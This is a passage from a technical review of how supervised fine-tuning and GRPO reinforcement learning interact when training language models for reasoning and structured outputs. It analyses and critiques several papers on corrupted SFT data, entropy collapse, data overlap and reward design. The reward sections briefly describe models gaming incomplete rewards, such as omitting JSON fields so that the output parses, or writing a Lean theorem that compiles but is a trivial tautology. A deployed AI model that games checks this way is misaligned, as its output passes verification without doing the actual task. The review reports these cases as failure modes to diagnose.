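If SFT matters because it teaches the format, it should work even when the content of the examples is wrong. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They started with OLMo-2-1B, a base model with 1 billion parameters. The model had to put its reasoning inside tags and its final answer after four hash signs, and the grader accepted only answers that matched this pattern exactly.

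They wanted the errors to be realistic, so they first collected 601 wrong solutions from a trial run of GRPO and sorted them by hand. Six kinds of error covered 93.5% of them:

- arithmetic mistakes
- numbers that appear from nowhere
- the wrong operation
- a number from the problem used in the wrong place
- an unnecessary step
- a missing step

A script then planted one such error in a correct solution and recalculated everything after it, so the result still looked like a solution. In one problem, the correct solution computes 6 × 2 = 12 and then 12 × 3/2 = 18. In a corrupted version, the 6 is replaced by an 8 that does not appear in the problem, so the lines become 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 × 3/2 = 24, and the final answer is 24.

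The team built 360 corrupted training sets by combining six kinds of error, two error positions (the first or last equation), ten shares of corrupted examples from 10% to 100%, and three choices of which part was wrong (the reasoning, the final answer or both). An uncorrupted set brought the total to 361. After SFT on each set, they ran GRPO on the original problems with correct reference answers, sampling eight outputs at a time for 40,000 steps.

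They also wrote much shorter "form-only" examples, each a single addition in the required layout. Half of these sets had correct sums, and the other half had nonsense sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. The sets ranged from 8 to 256 examples.

The results below are for pass@2 on the 1,319 test problems.

| SFT examples | After SFT (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0 |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.6 | 60.7 |
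| GSM8K solutions, all corrupted (average) | 13.8 | about 60 |
| Eight correct sums | – | 60.9 |
| Eight wrong sums | – | 69.3 |
| Best set of correct sums | – | 69.8 |

Corruption greatly lowered the SFT models' scores, but GRPO recovered nearly all of the loss. The worst SFT model scored close to zero, 43.57 points below the uncorrupted one. After GRPO, the average at every level of corruption was within half a point of the run that began with correct solutions, and no configuration was more than 1.83 points below that run.

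Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the model the form of an answer and RL finds the method. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) had already made the first point, describing SFT as stabilising the output format so that RL can work. The new experiment is stronger evidence for it, because the model could not have learned useful arithmetic from eight wrong sums.

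The headline figure of 69.3% needs some caution because it is the best result from six sets of wrong sums. Eight correct sums led to only 60.9%. It would be strange if wrong arithmetic prepared a model better than right arithmetic, so the 8.4-point gap probably reflects variation between runs, but Misra and colleagues report no repeated runs that would settle this. The wider pattern is more convincing. Apart from the run with eight correct sums, nearly all the form-only runs beat all 361 runs that used full solutions.

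Misra and colleagues suggest that the full solutions did worse because they tie the model to particular ways of solving problems, which leaves RL less room to explore. The amount of training also differs. With their settings, training on eight examples takes eight weight updates, while training on the full set takes about 6,900. The experiment changes the content and the amount of SFT together, so it can't separate the two explanations.

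Misra and colleagues also report that accuracy after SFT has almost no correlation with accuracy after GRPO (between −0.06 and 0.00, depending on *k*). This is less informative than it looks, because the 361 runs on full solutions all ended within a couple of points of one another, leaving very little variation to predict.

The second half of their conclusion, that RL finds the method, may also give RL too much credit. The starting model already solved 22% of the problems in one attempt. After RL alone, it solved 80.1% at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32), and the other models scored less than ten points higher. The model therefore had much of the ability to solve these problems without SFT, and combining SFT with GRPO made that ability far more reliable.

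All of this comes from one small model and one mathematics dataset. The form is also very simple, with only a few tags and a marker before the answer. A UML diagram or a nested JSON record has far more form to learn, and eight examples may not cover it. Form and content are also harder to separate in a database query, because a query that names a nonexistent column is wrong in both respects. A closer test for structured outputs would run SFT on records that fit the schema but contain the wrong values, and then apply RL. This test would require few resources.

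### Models that manage without SFT

RL alone does much better when the starting model can already follow the format. The clearest evidence comes from *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which tested all four models needed to separate the effects of SFT and RL. Its method, CoT2Edit, teaches a model to accept a new fact in its prompt and use it to reason inside tags and answer, even if the fact contradicts what the model learned before. The reward combines a score for the right answer with a score for using the tags and keywords such as "step".

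The table gives the percentage of successful edits on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts.

| Starting model | No training | RL alone | SFT alone | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.1 | 86.8 | 91.0 | 93.6 |
| Falcon3-10B | 57.3 | 92.7 | 96.9 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.7 | 87.1 | 92.1 | 99.0 |

For Llama-3-8B, the two stages together added 38.5 points, and RL alone achieved 31.7 of them. Skipping SFT therefore cost 6.8 points, while skipping RL cost only 2.6. (Fu and colleagues call the three starting models "base LLMs", which leaves it unclear whether they had been through instruction tuning.)

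Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other datasets, for nine comparisons in all. SFT followed by RL beat RL alone in all nine, by 2.4 to 11.9 points. RL alone beat SFT alone in two. With Qwen3-14B, it scored 90.9% against 86.5% on a version of CounterFact in which the new fact is buried in ordinary text. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 90.8% against 88.8% on ZsRE, a set of factual questions. SFT used about 2,000 examples and GRPO about 10,000, so these figures don't show which method works better with the same data.

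Adding SFT before RL also made models worse at answering unrelated questions correctly after an edit. When Fu and colleagues tested this on ZsRE, models trained with RL alone scored between 80% and 90%, and adding SFT first lowered the score by 4 to 7 points. They suspect that SFT made the models overfit to the patterns in its examples, so they kept the SFT stage small.

In *AdaTooler-V*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found a smaller loss from skipping SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, to answer questions about images and videos. The model can call tools that crop an image, pick out a frame, cut a clip or draw a path. The average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 for the starting model, 65.9 after GRPO alone and 67.6 after SFT and then GRPO. The SFT stage used about 100,000 examples and added 1.7 points to the final score, which is hard to reconcile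 with the paper's claim that SFT is indispensable.

However, their benchmarks are a poor test of whether the model learned to write tool calls, because it can answer many of the questions without tools. When Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model by RL with text reasoning only, it averaged 65.5, almost the same as the 65.9 from RL alone with tools available. RL alone may therefore have improved the model's answers while teaching it little about using tools, and a benchmark that required valid calls might have shown a larger loss from skipping SFT.

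RL alone can also beat SFT alone by a wide margin. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the best explanation for a set of observations. In each of the 1,920 training problems, the model had to choose the more likely of two causes, supply a missing fact, or write a short program that accounts for a set of examples. Each prompt specified the required layout. The starting models could be expected to follow it because they had already been through instruction tuning or training on reasoning.

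For two of these models, the team compared GRPO with SFT on the same problems, then tested both on 11 tasks that were not in the training data. The table shows the average change from the starting model in percentage points. In addition to the reward for correct answers, the full method has two rewards based on a second language model's judgment of whether the reasoning covers the evidence and whether it moves from the evidence to the explanation.

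| Starting model | SFT alone | GRPO, correctness only | GRPO, full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.4 | +5.9 | +8.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.4 | +3.8 | +7.3 |

The SFT examples may have made SFT a weak baseline. Another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, wrote their reasoning after seeing the right answer, and the prompts mostly asked for three to five sentences. Training a model that normally reasons at length to imitate such short explanations could easily hurt its performance. The averages also depend heavily on one task. For the DeepSeek model, solving murder mysteries accounts for 72% of the total gain from correctness-only GRPO, and the average gain on the other ten tasks is 1.1 points.

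The choice of training problems also mattered. When Salimi and colleagues instead ran correctness-only GRPO on a similar number of general reasoning problems, both models scored slightly lower than before training. They did not test SFT followed by GRPO, so their experiments show that RL can work without SFT, but not whether doing SFT first would have improved the results.

### Does the starting success rate explain the difference?

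These results suggest that RL needs SFT only if the starting model hardly ever writes an output that the verifier can score. Chen and Wang's starting model wrote no UML, and RL alone failed. Fu et al. and Wang et al. started with models that were already right more than half the time, and RL alone achieved most of the gain.

The starting rate doesn't have to be high. In the *GDPO* experiment on tool calls, GRPO alone taught the model the layout from a starting rate of 4.7%. At that rate, about a third of groups of eight outputs would contain at least one with the right layout, assuming the rate is the same for every prompt. Because layout had its own reward, a well-formed call could score above a malformed one even when both were wrong. If only right answers earn a reward, the rate of right answers matters instead, because well-formed wrong answers don't help.

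The corrupted-SFT study fits this explanation less well. OLMo-2-1B started with a success rate of 22%, so it should have had plenty of mixed groups. If every problem were equally hard, 86% of groups of eight would be mixed, and although real problems vary, GRPO should still have had a lot to learn from. Yet RL alone achieved little. Form-only SFT followed by GRPO scored 39 points higher at pass@1, and the best of those runs reached 69.8% at pass@2, which its pass@1 score can't exceed. RL alone therefore ended at about 31% or lower. If the same strict grader produced the starting figure of 22%, RL alone gained at most nine points in 40,000 steps.

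The worst of the corrupted SFT models began RL with a success rate near zero but ended close to 60%, far ahead of the model that had started with a higher success rate.

The corrupted model could recover because it still occasionally produced a right answer. Its pass@2 score was about 0.04%, or roughly one success in 5,000 attempts. The run sampled 320,000 outputs, so even without any improvement it would have produced about 64 right answers, and each improvement makes the next success more likely. The type of corruption may also have helped. On average, the most damaging type was correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. A model trained on such examples can work out the right number and then write down a different one. Because this error is the same in every problem, rewarding a few correct answers might be enough to fix it.

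The base model lacked this consistency, and Misra and colleagues describe its outputs after RL alone as poorly formatted. When layout and arithmetic both vary within a group, a correct answer may fail because a marker is missing, and GRPO then makes the good reasoning less likely along with the bad layout. Once SFT has made the layout uniform, differences in reward come mostly from the content. This would explain why consistent form matters even for a model that can already earn some reward, but none of these studies measured it directly. That would require recording validity and correctness separately throughout a run of RL alone.

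The starting success rate still helps in deciding whether to include SFT when that rate is near zero. If none of a few hundred samples from the starting model, with the intended prompt, earns a reward, RL alone is likely to waste compute. Above that level, RL can start without SFT, but the final result may still be worse than with SFT first. Three studies here report scores for both RL alone and SFT followed by the same RL algorithm. In all three, SFT followed by RL did better on the main measure, by margins ranging from 1.7 points to more than 30.

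A small amount of SFT also takes little compute. Misra and colleagues estimate that each form-only SFT run took 7 to 26 seconds on one GPU, compared with almost three hours for GRPO. There is little reason to skip SFT when a handful of examples is enough to teach the format.

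## How much SFT to do, and which examples to keep for RL

Eight examples may be enough to teach a few tags, but many structured outputs need far more SFT because the model also has to learn the names and conventions of a specialised field. Accuracy usually keeps rising as SFT continues, but the model's attempts at the same prompt also become more alike, and GRPO can only learn from differences between them. More SFT can therefore lower the score after RL even when it raises the score before RL.

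### Six SFT checkpoints for building regulations

In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of SFT for P4IR, their system that reads a clause of Singapore's building regulations and writes a code skeleton for a Python program that checks buildings against that clause. The skeleton contains the classes, functions, parameters and nesting, and a programmer later fills in the empty function bodies. The data came from a real project, with 664 training pairs and 68 test pairs. The largest skeletons have 80 functions.

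The verifier lists the signature of every class and function, including its place in the hierarchy. It then compares the model's set of signatures $\hat S$ with the reference set $S$ using Jaccard similarity:

$$R = \frac{|S \cap \hat S|}{|S \cup \hat S|}$$

Suppose the reference is a class `Airwell` with one method, `GetClearHeight`, and the model names the method `GetClearHeightandWidth`. The reference and the output have three distinct signatures between them and share one, so the reward is 0.33. Code that Python can't parse loses 1 point, which cancels the highest possible similarity score. An output loses 3 points if it is under 100 tokens long and its length differs from the reference's by more than 25 tokens.

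Both parts of the reward mattered. Without the two penalties, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps and began to leave out the space after `def` or write a single empty function. Without the similarity score, the model did not clearly improve, and it later slowly got worse.

Shi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct for 14 epochs of SFT (an epoch is one pass through the training examples). They ran GRPO from six checkpoints from that training, with groups of 16, 2,000 steps and three random seeds per checkpoint. Their main measure is tree edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and renamings needed to turn the model's outline into the reference. The `Airwell` mistake counts as one edit.

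| SFT epochs | Edit distance after SFT | Edit distance after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.72 | 30.48 |
| 6 | 32.96 | 28.13 |
| 8 | 25.93 | 22.24 |
| 10 | 29.24 | 23.00 |
| 12 | 24.38 | almost unchanged |
| 14 | – | almost unchanged |

GRPO barely helped the models from epochs 12 and 14. A lack of room to improve can't be the reason, since the epoch-12 model was still 24 edits away from the average reference.

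The paper's headline result is that GRPO reduced the epoch 10 checkpoint's edit distance by 21.3%, from 29.24 to 23.00. But a team that planned to stop after SFT would have picked epoch 12, which scored 24.38 without any RL. Compared with that model, 23.00 is an improvement of about 6%, and the best result, 22.24 from epoch 8, is an improvement of about 9%.

Even these smaller figures are uncertain. The SFT model got worse between epochs 8 and 10, then much better by epoch 12. With one SFT run and 68 test items, some of that is probably noise, and a checkpoint that scored badly by chance will seem to gain more from RL. The three seeds don't reduce this uncertainty because they repeat only the GRPO stage. Shi and colleagues don't describe a separate validation set, so they seem to have identified the best epochs on the test items. Some test items share a regulation text or a reference skeleton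 with training items, which could favour the SFT models that trained longest.

Much of GRPO's effect was to remove invented code. Some SFT outputs contained long series of made-up methods, such as `GetIntersectedEle2` to `GetIntersectedEle10`. Across all six checkpoints, outlines averaged 21.6 classes and functions that were not in the reference before GRPO, and 18.6 after. The remaining names were still often wrong. At epoch 8, the average Jaccard similarity on the test set rose only from 0.25 to 0.29, though this measure is strict about naming.

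### Entropy, and how to monitor it

Shi and colleagues attribute the failure at epochs 12 and 14 to a collapse in *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, and the logarithm is natural, so entropy is in nats. If a model gives equal probability to two column names, the entropy at that point is 0.69 nats. If it gives one of them 99%, the entropy is 0.06 nats, and eight samples will all contain that name 92% of the time.

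The entropy of the epoch-12 and epoch-14 models fell almost to zero during generation. A model in that state produces nearly the same outline 16 times, so few groups are mixed. The epoch-8 and epoch-10 models kept a moderate entropy throughout. The epoch-4 model had the highest entropy but gained only 1.24 edits from GRPO, presumably because many of its varied attempts were bad. High entropy is therefore useful only if the variety includes better answers.

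A more extreme comparison comes from mathematics. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a 4-billion-parameter base model for either 2 or 32 epochs of SFT and then ran the same GRPO recipe on both versions. The longer SFT cut entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. The 32-epoch model had a higher average score than the 2-epoch model before RL (10.0 against 9.1) but a lower one afterwards (14.9 against 17.0).

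Their results on tool use are mixed. They trained Qwen3-8B on τ-bench, which tests whether a model can serve simulated customers by calling tools. After RL, the model with more SFT scored lower on the retail tasks (70.3 against 78.3) but higher on the airline tasks (19.9 against 16.1). The paper's text describes this model as worse on both, which contradicts the paper's table.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found that the checkpoint with the highest SFT score was the worst one to start RL from. They tested code generation with three seeds, giving Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model, between 1 and 5.8 epochs of SFT. Over that range, pass@1 before RL rose from 15.1% to 18.7%, while entropy fell from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. The best pass@10 during GRPO fell from 80.6% to 48.1%.

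The size of that drop is doubtful because the 80.6% and 48.1% come from quick evaluations during training, with 20 samples for each of 40 problems. When Aphale and Liu drew 128 samples per problem, pass@10 after RL was 59.7% for the least-trained checkpoint and 55.3% for the most-trained one, a much smaller gap. In that evaluation, RL lowered pass@10 at every amount of SFT, and most for the most-trained checkpoint.

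The inversion also disappeared with a stronger model. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B started RL with a pass@1 of 35% to 41%, and every checkpoint ended with a pass@10 between 84% and 89%. Aphale and Liu argue that it succeeded often enough for most groups to keep their signal. The most-trained Qwen model fell to a pass@1 of 2% by step 200 in one run. At that rate, only about 15% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures, if all problems were equally hard. The missing signal explains why a model stops learning, but not so well why this one got so much worse.

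Entropy is worth recording, even if it is an imperfect guide, because measuring it takes little compute. Aphale and Liu run the model once on each of 40 prompts, without generating an answer, and average the entropy of the first token. They repeat this on five prompts every ten steps of GRPO. A fast early decline is a reason to stop the run. Between steps 10 and 150, the lowest entropy among the five prompts fell by 24% for the least-trained checkpoint and by 64% for the most-trained one.

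The entropy cut-off of 0.18 nats probably won't carry over to other models or formats. DeepSeek-Coder had an entropy of 0.185 after 5.8 epochs and did well, while the Qwen checkpoint with 3.8 epochs had more entropy than the one with 2.9 but did worse. First-token entropy is also a poor measure for JSON output, since the first token will nearly always be an opening brace. For structured outputs, it makes more sense to measure entropy where the model chooses content, such as a field's value or a table's name, and to compare checkpoints of the same model.

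Self-BLEU also measures variety, by how much the wording of different outputs overlaps. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* finds, again in mathematics, that entropy and self-BLEU are better guides to when to stop SFT than the evaluation score.

### RL on prompts that SFT has already used

Long SFT can make a model's answers uniform. Reusing the SFT prompts for RL may do the same, because the model has already seen their answers. Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026) tested this directly in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*.

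Autoformalisation means translating mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language, in this case Lean 4. The model writes only the statement of a theorem, with the keyword `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean's compiler then checks that the statement is well formed, which requires that its types are suitable and that the library names it uses exist. For problems that ask for a value, such as the sum of $k^2/2^k$ over all positive $k$, Su and colleagues added the answer (here, 6) to the prompt so the model only had to translate.

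The starting model was Qwen3-8B, an instruction-tuned model, with thinking mode switched off. SFT ran for two epochs on 20,000 problems, each paired with a Lean statement. GRPO then used about 16,000 problems from the same four sources, with eight attempts at each. In three runs, 0%, 30% or 100% of these problems had already appeared in SFT. A fourth run applied GRPO without SFT.

A statement that doesn't compile gets a reward of 0. If it compiles, another language model, Gemini Flash 3, compares it with a reference and scores it from 0 to 1. In the evaluation, a statement counts as accurate if it compiles and this judge scores it at least 0.7. Gaokao-Formal has 495 problems from China's university entrance examination, and PutnamBench has 672 harder ones from an undergraduate competition. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeed.

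| Model | Gaokao: compiles | Gaokao: accurate | Putnam: compiles | Putnam: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.9 | 10.2 | 11.3 | 3.3 |
| SFT model | 61.8 | 41.0 | 28.5 | 14.3 |
| RL alone | 50.9 | 28.1 | 36.1 | 11.9 |
| SFT, then RL, 0% overlap | 77.6 | 51.4 | 47.9 | 23.6 |
| SFT, then RL, 30% overlap | 76.4 | 48.6 | 46.4 | 22.9 |
| SFT, then RL, 100% overlap | 62.9 | 40.6 | 29.1 | 14.7 |

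Training with GRPO on entirely new problems (0% overlap) added 10.4 points of accuracy on Gaokao-Formal and 9.3 on PutnamBench. Training on problems the model had already seen (100% overlap) changed accuracy by less than half a point on either test. Each condition had only one run, so the differences between 0% and 30% overlap could be noise. The difference between 0% and 100% is much larger and appears on both tests.

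Su and colleagues suggest that the reward was already close to its maximum on familiar problems, which left GRPO little to improve. Entropy was lower in the runs with more overlap, which is consistent with this explanation. But the run with 30% overlap had the highest average reward in training. If familiar problems earn higher rewards, one would expect the run with 100% overlap to have had the highest.

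They also offer a simpler explanation, that the model saw more distinct problems. It saw about 36,000 across the two stages with no overlap, but only 20,000 with full overlap. One could separate the two explanations by continuing SFT on the 16,000 new pairs and comparing the result with GRPO on the same problems, but Su and colleagues didn't do this. If SFT gained just as much, the benefit would come from the new data, and we would learn little about RL from it.

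RL can still help on prompts the model has already seen in SFT. P4IR appears to have used the same 664 pairs in both stages, and GRPO still improved results at epochs 8 and 10. One explanation that fits both studies is that reusing prompts does harm once the model has largely memorised the answers. If so, when a dataset is too small to hold out prompts for RL, stopping SFT earlier might give some of the same benefit.

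### Statements that compile but mean something else

In the Lean study, the gain from GRPO came almost entirely from more statements compiling. On Gaokao-Formal, 66% of the statements that compiled were accurate both before GRPO (41.0 out of 61.8) and after GRPO with new problems (51.4 out of 77.6). On PutnamBench, the share was 50% before and 49% after. Translation may still have improved somewhat if the additional statements that compiled came from harder problems, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

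This is still a useful gain. Compiling in Lean is much harder than producing valid JSON, and blocking ungrammatical tokens wouldn't guarantee that a statement compiles. On Gaokao-Formal, the SFT model already produced an accurate statement within eight attempts for 70.9% of problems, and GRPO raised this only to 72.7%. GRPO therefore mainly made the model succeed more reliably on problems it could already solve there. On PutnamBench, the same measure rose more, from 34.2% to 43.0%.

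A compile rate alone can hide very poor translations. One Putnam problem is to find how many regions $n$ great circles in general position divide a sphere into, and the answer is $n^2 - n + 2$. A model in the study produced a theorem stating that $n^2 - n + 2$ equals $n^2 - n + 2$. The theorem compiles but mentions no circles or sphere, and the judge gave it 0.

Su and colleagues report that two outside models tested on Gaokao-Formal had gaps of more than 30 points between how often their outputs compiled and how often they had the right meaning. Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B's outputs compiled 84.2% of the time but were accurate only 44.6% of the time, a gap of 39.6 points, and Mathesis-7B had a gap of 34.3 points. The study's own models had gaps of 21 to 28 points after SFT, GRPO or both.

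Both outside models have higher compile rates than every model that Su and colleagues trained, but the model with 0% overlap has the highest accuracy on Gaokao-Formal. That reversal deserves some caution, because the judge that scored accuracy also supplied this model's training reward, and the outside models were sampled at a lower temperature. On PutnamBench, the outside models lead on both compile rate and accuracy.

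### Choosing varied examples for SFT

The choice of SFT examples also affects how much variety is left for RL. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) compares sets of correct solutions with more and less varied reasoning. The method uses a set of rules to label the steps in each solution, then converts their order and frequency into a vector. To build a diverse set, it groups similar vectors and, in each group, repeatedly picks the solution farthest from those already chosen. The comparison set contains the same number of solutions from one dense region of the vector space.

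Separate copies of OLMo3-7B were trained with SFT on each set and then with the same RL. On types of puzzle that had not appeared in SFT, the model trained on diverse examples scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8. This result comes from single runs, but selecting diverse examples also helped a different model in mathematics, raising average pass@8 after RL by 3.4 to 6.2 points. In the mathematics tests, one model wrote all the candidate solutions.

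Zhang, Wu and Li also checked whether diverse SFT affected the learning signal before RL. They sampled eight answers to each of 64 mathematics problems. After diverse SFT, 35 problems (54.7%) gave mixed groups, containing both correct and incorrect answers, compared with 30 (46.9%) after SFT on similar solutions, even though accuracy was slightly lower after diverse SFT. The difference is in the hoped-for direction, but it is only five problems.

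A deliberately narrow set of examples is also a weak baseline, and developers are more likely to pick solutions at random. The gains over random selection and four other methods were smaller, between 1.2% and 10.8% of the average score. Selection takes little compute, though. Processing 2.1 million solutions took about three hours on one machine without a GPU.

None of these tests involved structured outputs. A reasonable way to apply the idea to them would be to include different correct queries for the same question, or different reasoning before the same record, while keeping the layout fixed. Varying the layout too could bring back the inconsistent formatting that SFT is supposed to remove.

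### SFT scores that mislead

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of whether SFT scores predict results after RL. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the SFT score explained 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

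Two common training choices made the SFT score an especially misleading guide to performance after RL. One was repeating the same examples for more epochs, which kept raising the SFT score after it had stopped improving the final model. With Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, the SFT score improved for up to four epochs, but the score after RL levelled off after two. With Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT substantially raised the score before RL but lowered the score after RL. The other choice was training only on the shortest solutions, which raised SFT scores quickly but often led to worse models after RL than training on solutions of mixed length.

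For the same amount of SFT compute, two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. The first is the SFT loss on held-out examples, which starts to rise when the model overfits. This loss is only comparable between models trained on the same kind of data, because a different dataset changes it for reasons other than overfitting. The second is pass@64. The table shows how well each measure ranked the SFT models by their score after RL, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

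| What varied in SFT | Model | SFT score (pass@1) | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs and number of examples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Epochs and number of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

A correlation of 0.7 or more means the SFT score is still quite informative, although Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation in their corrupted-SFT study.

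Pass@64 can also mislead. In the code-generation experiment, it stayed between 89.7% and 93.2% at every amount of SFT, so it couldn't have identified the checkpoints that later did badly. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models trained with different versions of the SFT objective on logic puzzles, and pass@k with a large *k* didn't always rank them correctly either. One version, which learns only from tokens that the model already considers likely, gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base its best score before RL and its worst score after it.

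Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose changing the SFT objective. Their method, PEAR, gives less weight to a token if the model would be unlikely to write the rest of the example after it. They reason that the model will rarely produce such continuations during RL, so training on them is of little use. In the best case, PEAR raised the post-RL score on logic puzzles from 13.1% to 38.3%.

### Dividing the data and choosing a checkpoint

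The first step, before any training, is to hold back some prompts for RL. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough if the data contains many rewordings of the same request. Aphale and Liu also removed RL problems that were too close in meaning to any SFT problem.

The exact split of data between SFT and RL seems to matter less. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), a controlled study of tool use, reserves half of its prompts for GRPO after SFT. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) finds that a wide range of splits comes within 2% to 10% of the best result. The range widens for larger models, and experiments on small models predict it well, so a developer can try a few splits on a small model before training the large one.

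Saving a checkpoint at least once per epoch during SFT is worthwhile because storage costs little compared with repeating the run. If only an overtrained model is left, averaging its weights with those of the starting model can help. When Liu, Liu and colleagues averaged their 32-epoch model equally with the starting model, the average score after RL rose from 14.9 to 17.0, the same as for the 2-epoch model. Also resetting a small number of neurons raised it to 17.5, even though the resulting model scored only 5.4 before RL, compared with 10.0 for the overtrained one.

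That example is a good reason not to choose a checkpoint by its SFT score alone. Kang and colleagues suggest first discarding any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@k. This ranking can fail too, so it is sensible to check it with short RL runs from two or three of the remaining checkpoints, using a validation set separate from the final test. The best SFT checkpoint should stay in the comparison until the end, even if RL starts from a different one. In P4IR, leaving it out made a gain of about 6% look like 21%.

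## Building the reward, and what fails when part of it is removed

Once a developer has an SFT checkpoint and a set of unused prompts, they write the program that scores the model's outputs. RL improves whatever this program measures, but anything it leaves out can get worse, including behavior the model learned in SFT. Rewards for structured output usually check both form and content. Constrained decoding can often enforce the form without training, so the content checks matter more, although researchers have tested them less.

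### Two ways to combine the checks

Most of these rewards draw on the same few checks:

- whether the text parses
- whether the object fits the schema, with the required keys and types
- whether the right tags surround the reasoning and the answer
- how much of the content matches a reference
- whether the length is reasonable

How a reward combines these checks determines which of two flawed outputs scores higher. For example, the record about the two film directors has five values: two names, two nationalities and a true-or-false answer. One output might get all five values right but lack the final brace, so it doesn't parse. Another might be valid JSON but describe Ippolito as American and therefore set `are_same_nationality` to true, leaving three of the five values right.

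An additive reward gives 1 point if the record parses and, separately, content points in proportion to the share of values that are right. Scoring the content of a record that doesn't parse requires using the raw text, for example by measuring word overlap. A gated reward gives the content points only if the record parses.

| Answer | Additive, content worth 1 | Additive, content worth 4 | Gated, content worth 4 |
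|---|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Valid, three of five values right | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| All values right, final brace missing | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The additive reward scores the broken record above the valid one when content has more than 2.5 times the weight of parsing, while the gated reward always scores the valid one higher. In GRPO, which record scores higher can matter more than the size of the gap, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards.

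The gated order suits deployment, where a record that doesn't parse is useless. But if no output in a group parses, the group provides no training signal, whereas an additive reward could still separate good values from bad ones. This matters little after SFT, when most outputs usually parse, but the gate could stop RL from starting if the model rarely writes valid output.

When rewards are added together in GRPO, a parsing point that every output in a group earns also raises the group's average by the same amount, so it cancels out of the advantages. A form check that the model nearly always passes therefore has almost no effect on training, except when an output fails it.

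### Removing one check at a time

In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write recipes as JSON objects with ingredients, steps and nutritional information. Their reward adds 1 point if the text parses, 1 point if it contains all the required keys, up to 0.5 for word overlap with a reference recipe, and up to 0.4 for a markdown code fence labelled as JSON. It subtracts 0.01 if the length is outside the permitted range. They spell out GRPO as "Gradient Regularized Policy Optimization", but they credit *DeepSeekMath* for it and compute the advantage relative to the group, so the method appears to be ordinary GRPO under the wrong name.

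They then repeated the training with one check missing each time.

| Training | Valid JSON (%) | Structural accuracy (%) | Content score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.1 | 65.4 | 80.0 |
| RL, full reward | 92.1 | 89.7 | 84.5 |
| RL without the parsing reward | 68.3 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| RL without the required-keys reward | 90.5 | 45.6 | 85.0 |
| RL without the code-fence reward | 88.2 | 87.1 | 84.2 |

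Without the parsing reward, the model wrote valid JSON less often than the SFT model did. Without the required-keys reward, it wrote objects that parsed but lacked fields such as the steps, and its structural accuracy ended 20 points below the SFT model's. An object with fewer fields has fewer places for a syntax error, so a reward for parsing may encourage the model to leave some out. P4IR, the system for building regulations, failed in a similar way without its penalties.

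The table also shows that an output can count as structurally accurate without being valid JSON. In the run without the parsing reward, 85.2% of outputs were structurally accurate but only 68.3% parsed, so at least 16.9% passed the structural check without parsing. Presumably the check looks for the required keys in the text.

On GSM8K-JSON, a version of GSM8K that the model answers in JSON, Hu and Wu report structural accuracy of 85.4% for RL and 58.2% for SFT. They don't report how many problems either model solved, so the gap doesn't show whether RL improved mathematical accuracy.

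The content score hardly changes from one RL run to another, and the experiment that would explain why, removing the content reward, is missing. The score combines word overlap, which is also part of the reward, with a rating by GPT-4 Turbo, so some of RL's 4.5-point lead over SFT may come from training directly on part of the score.

The SFT baseline is also weak. It produced valid JSON 72.1% of the time on a single fixed schema, compared with 83.5% for Mistral-7B without training on the task. A better SFT model would have left much less for RL to fix.

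Hu and Wu observed that the parsing reward rose during the first 100 steps and the content reward rose later. They suggest that the model learns syntax first because the reward gives more weight to form. Syntax may instead be easier to learn, and a run with equal weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Partial credit for nearly valid JSON

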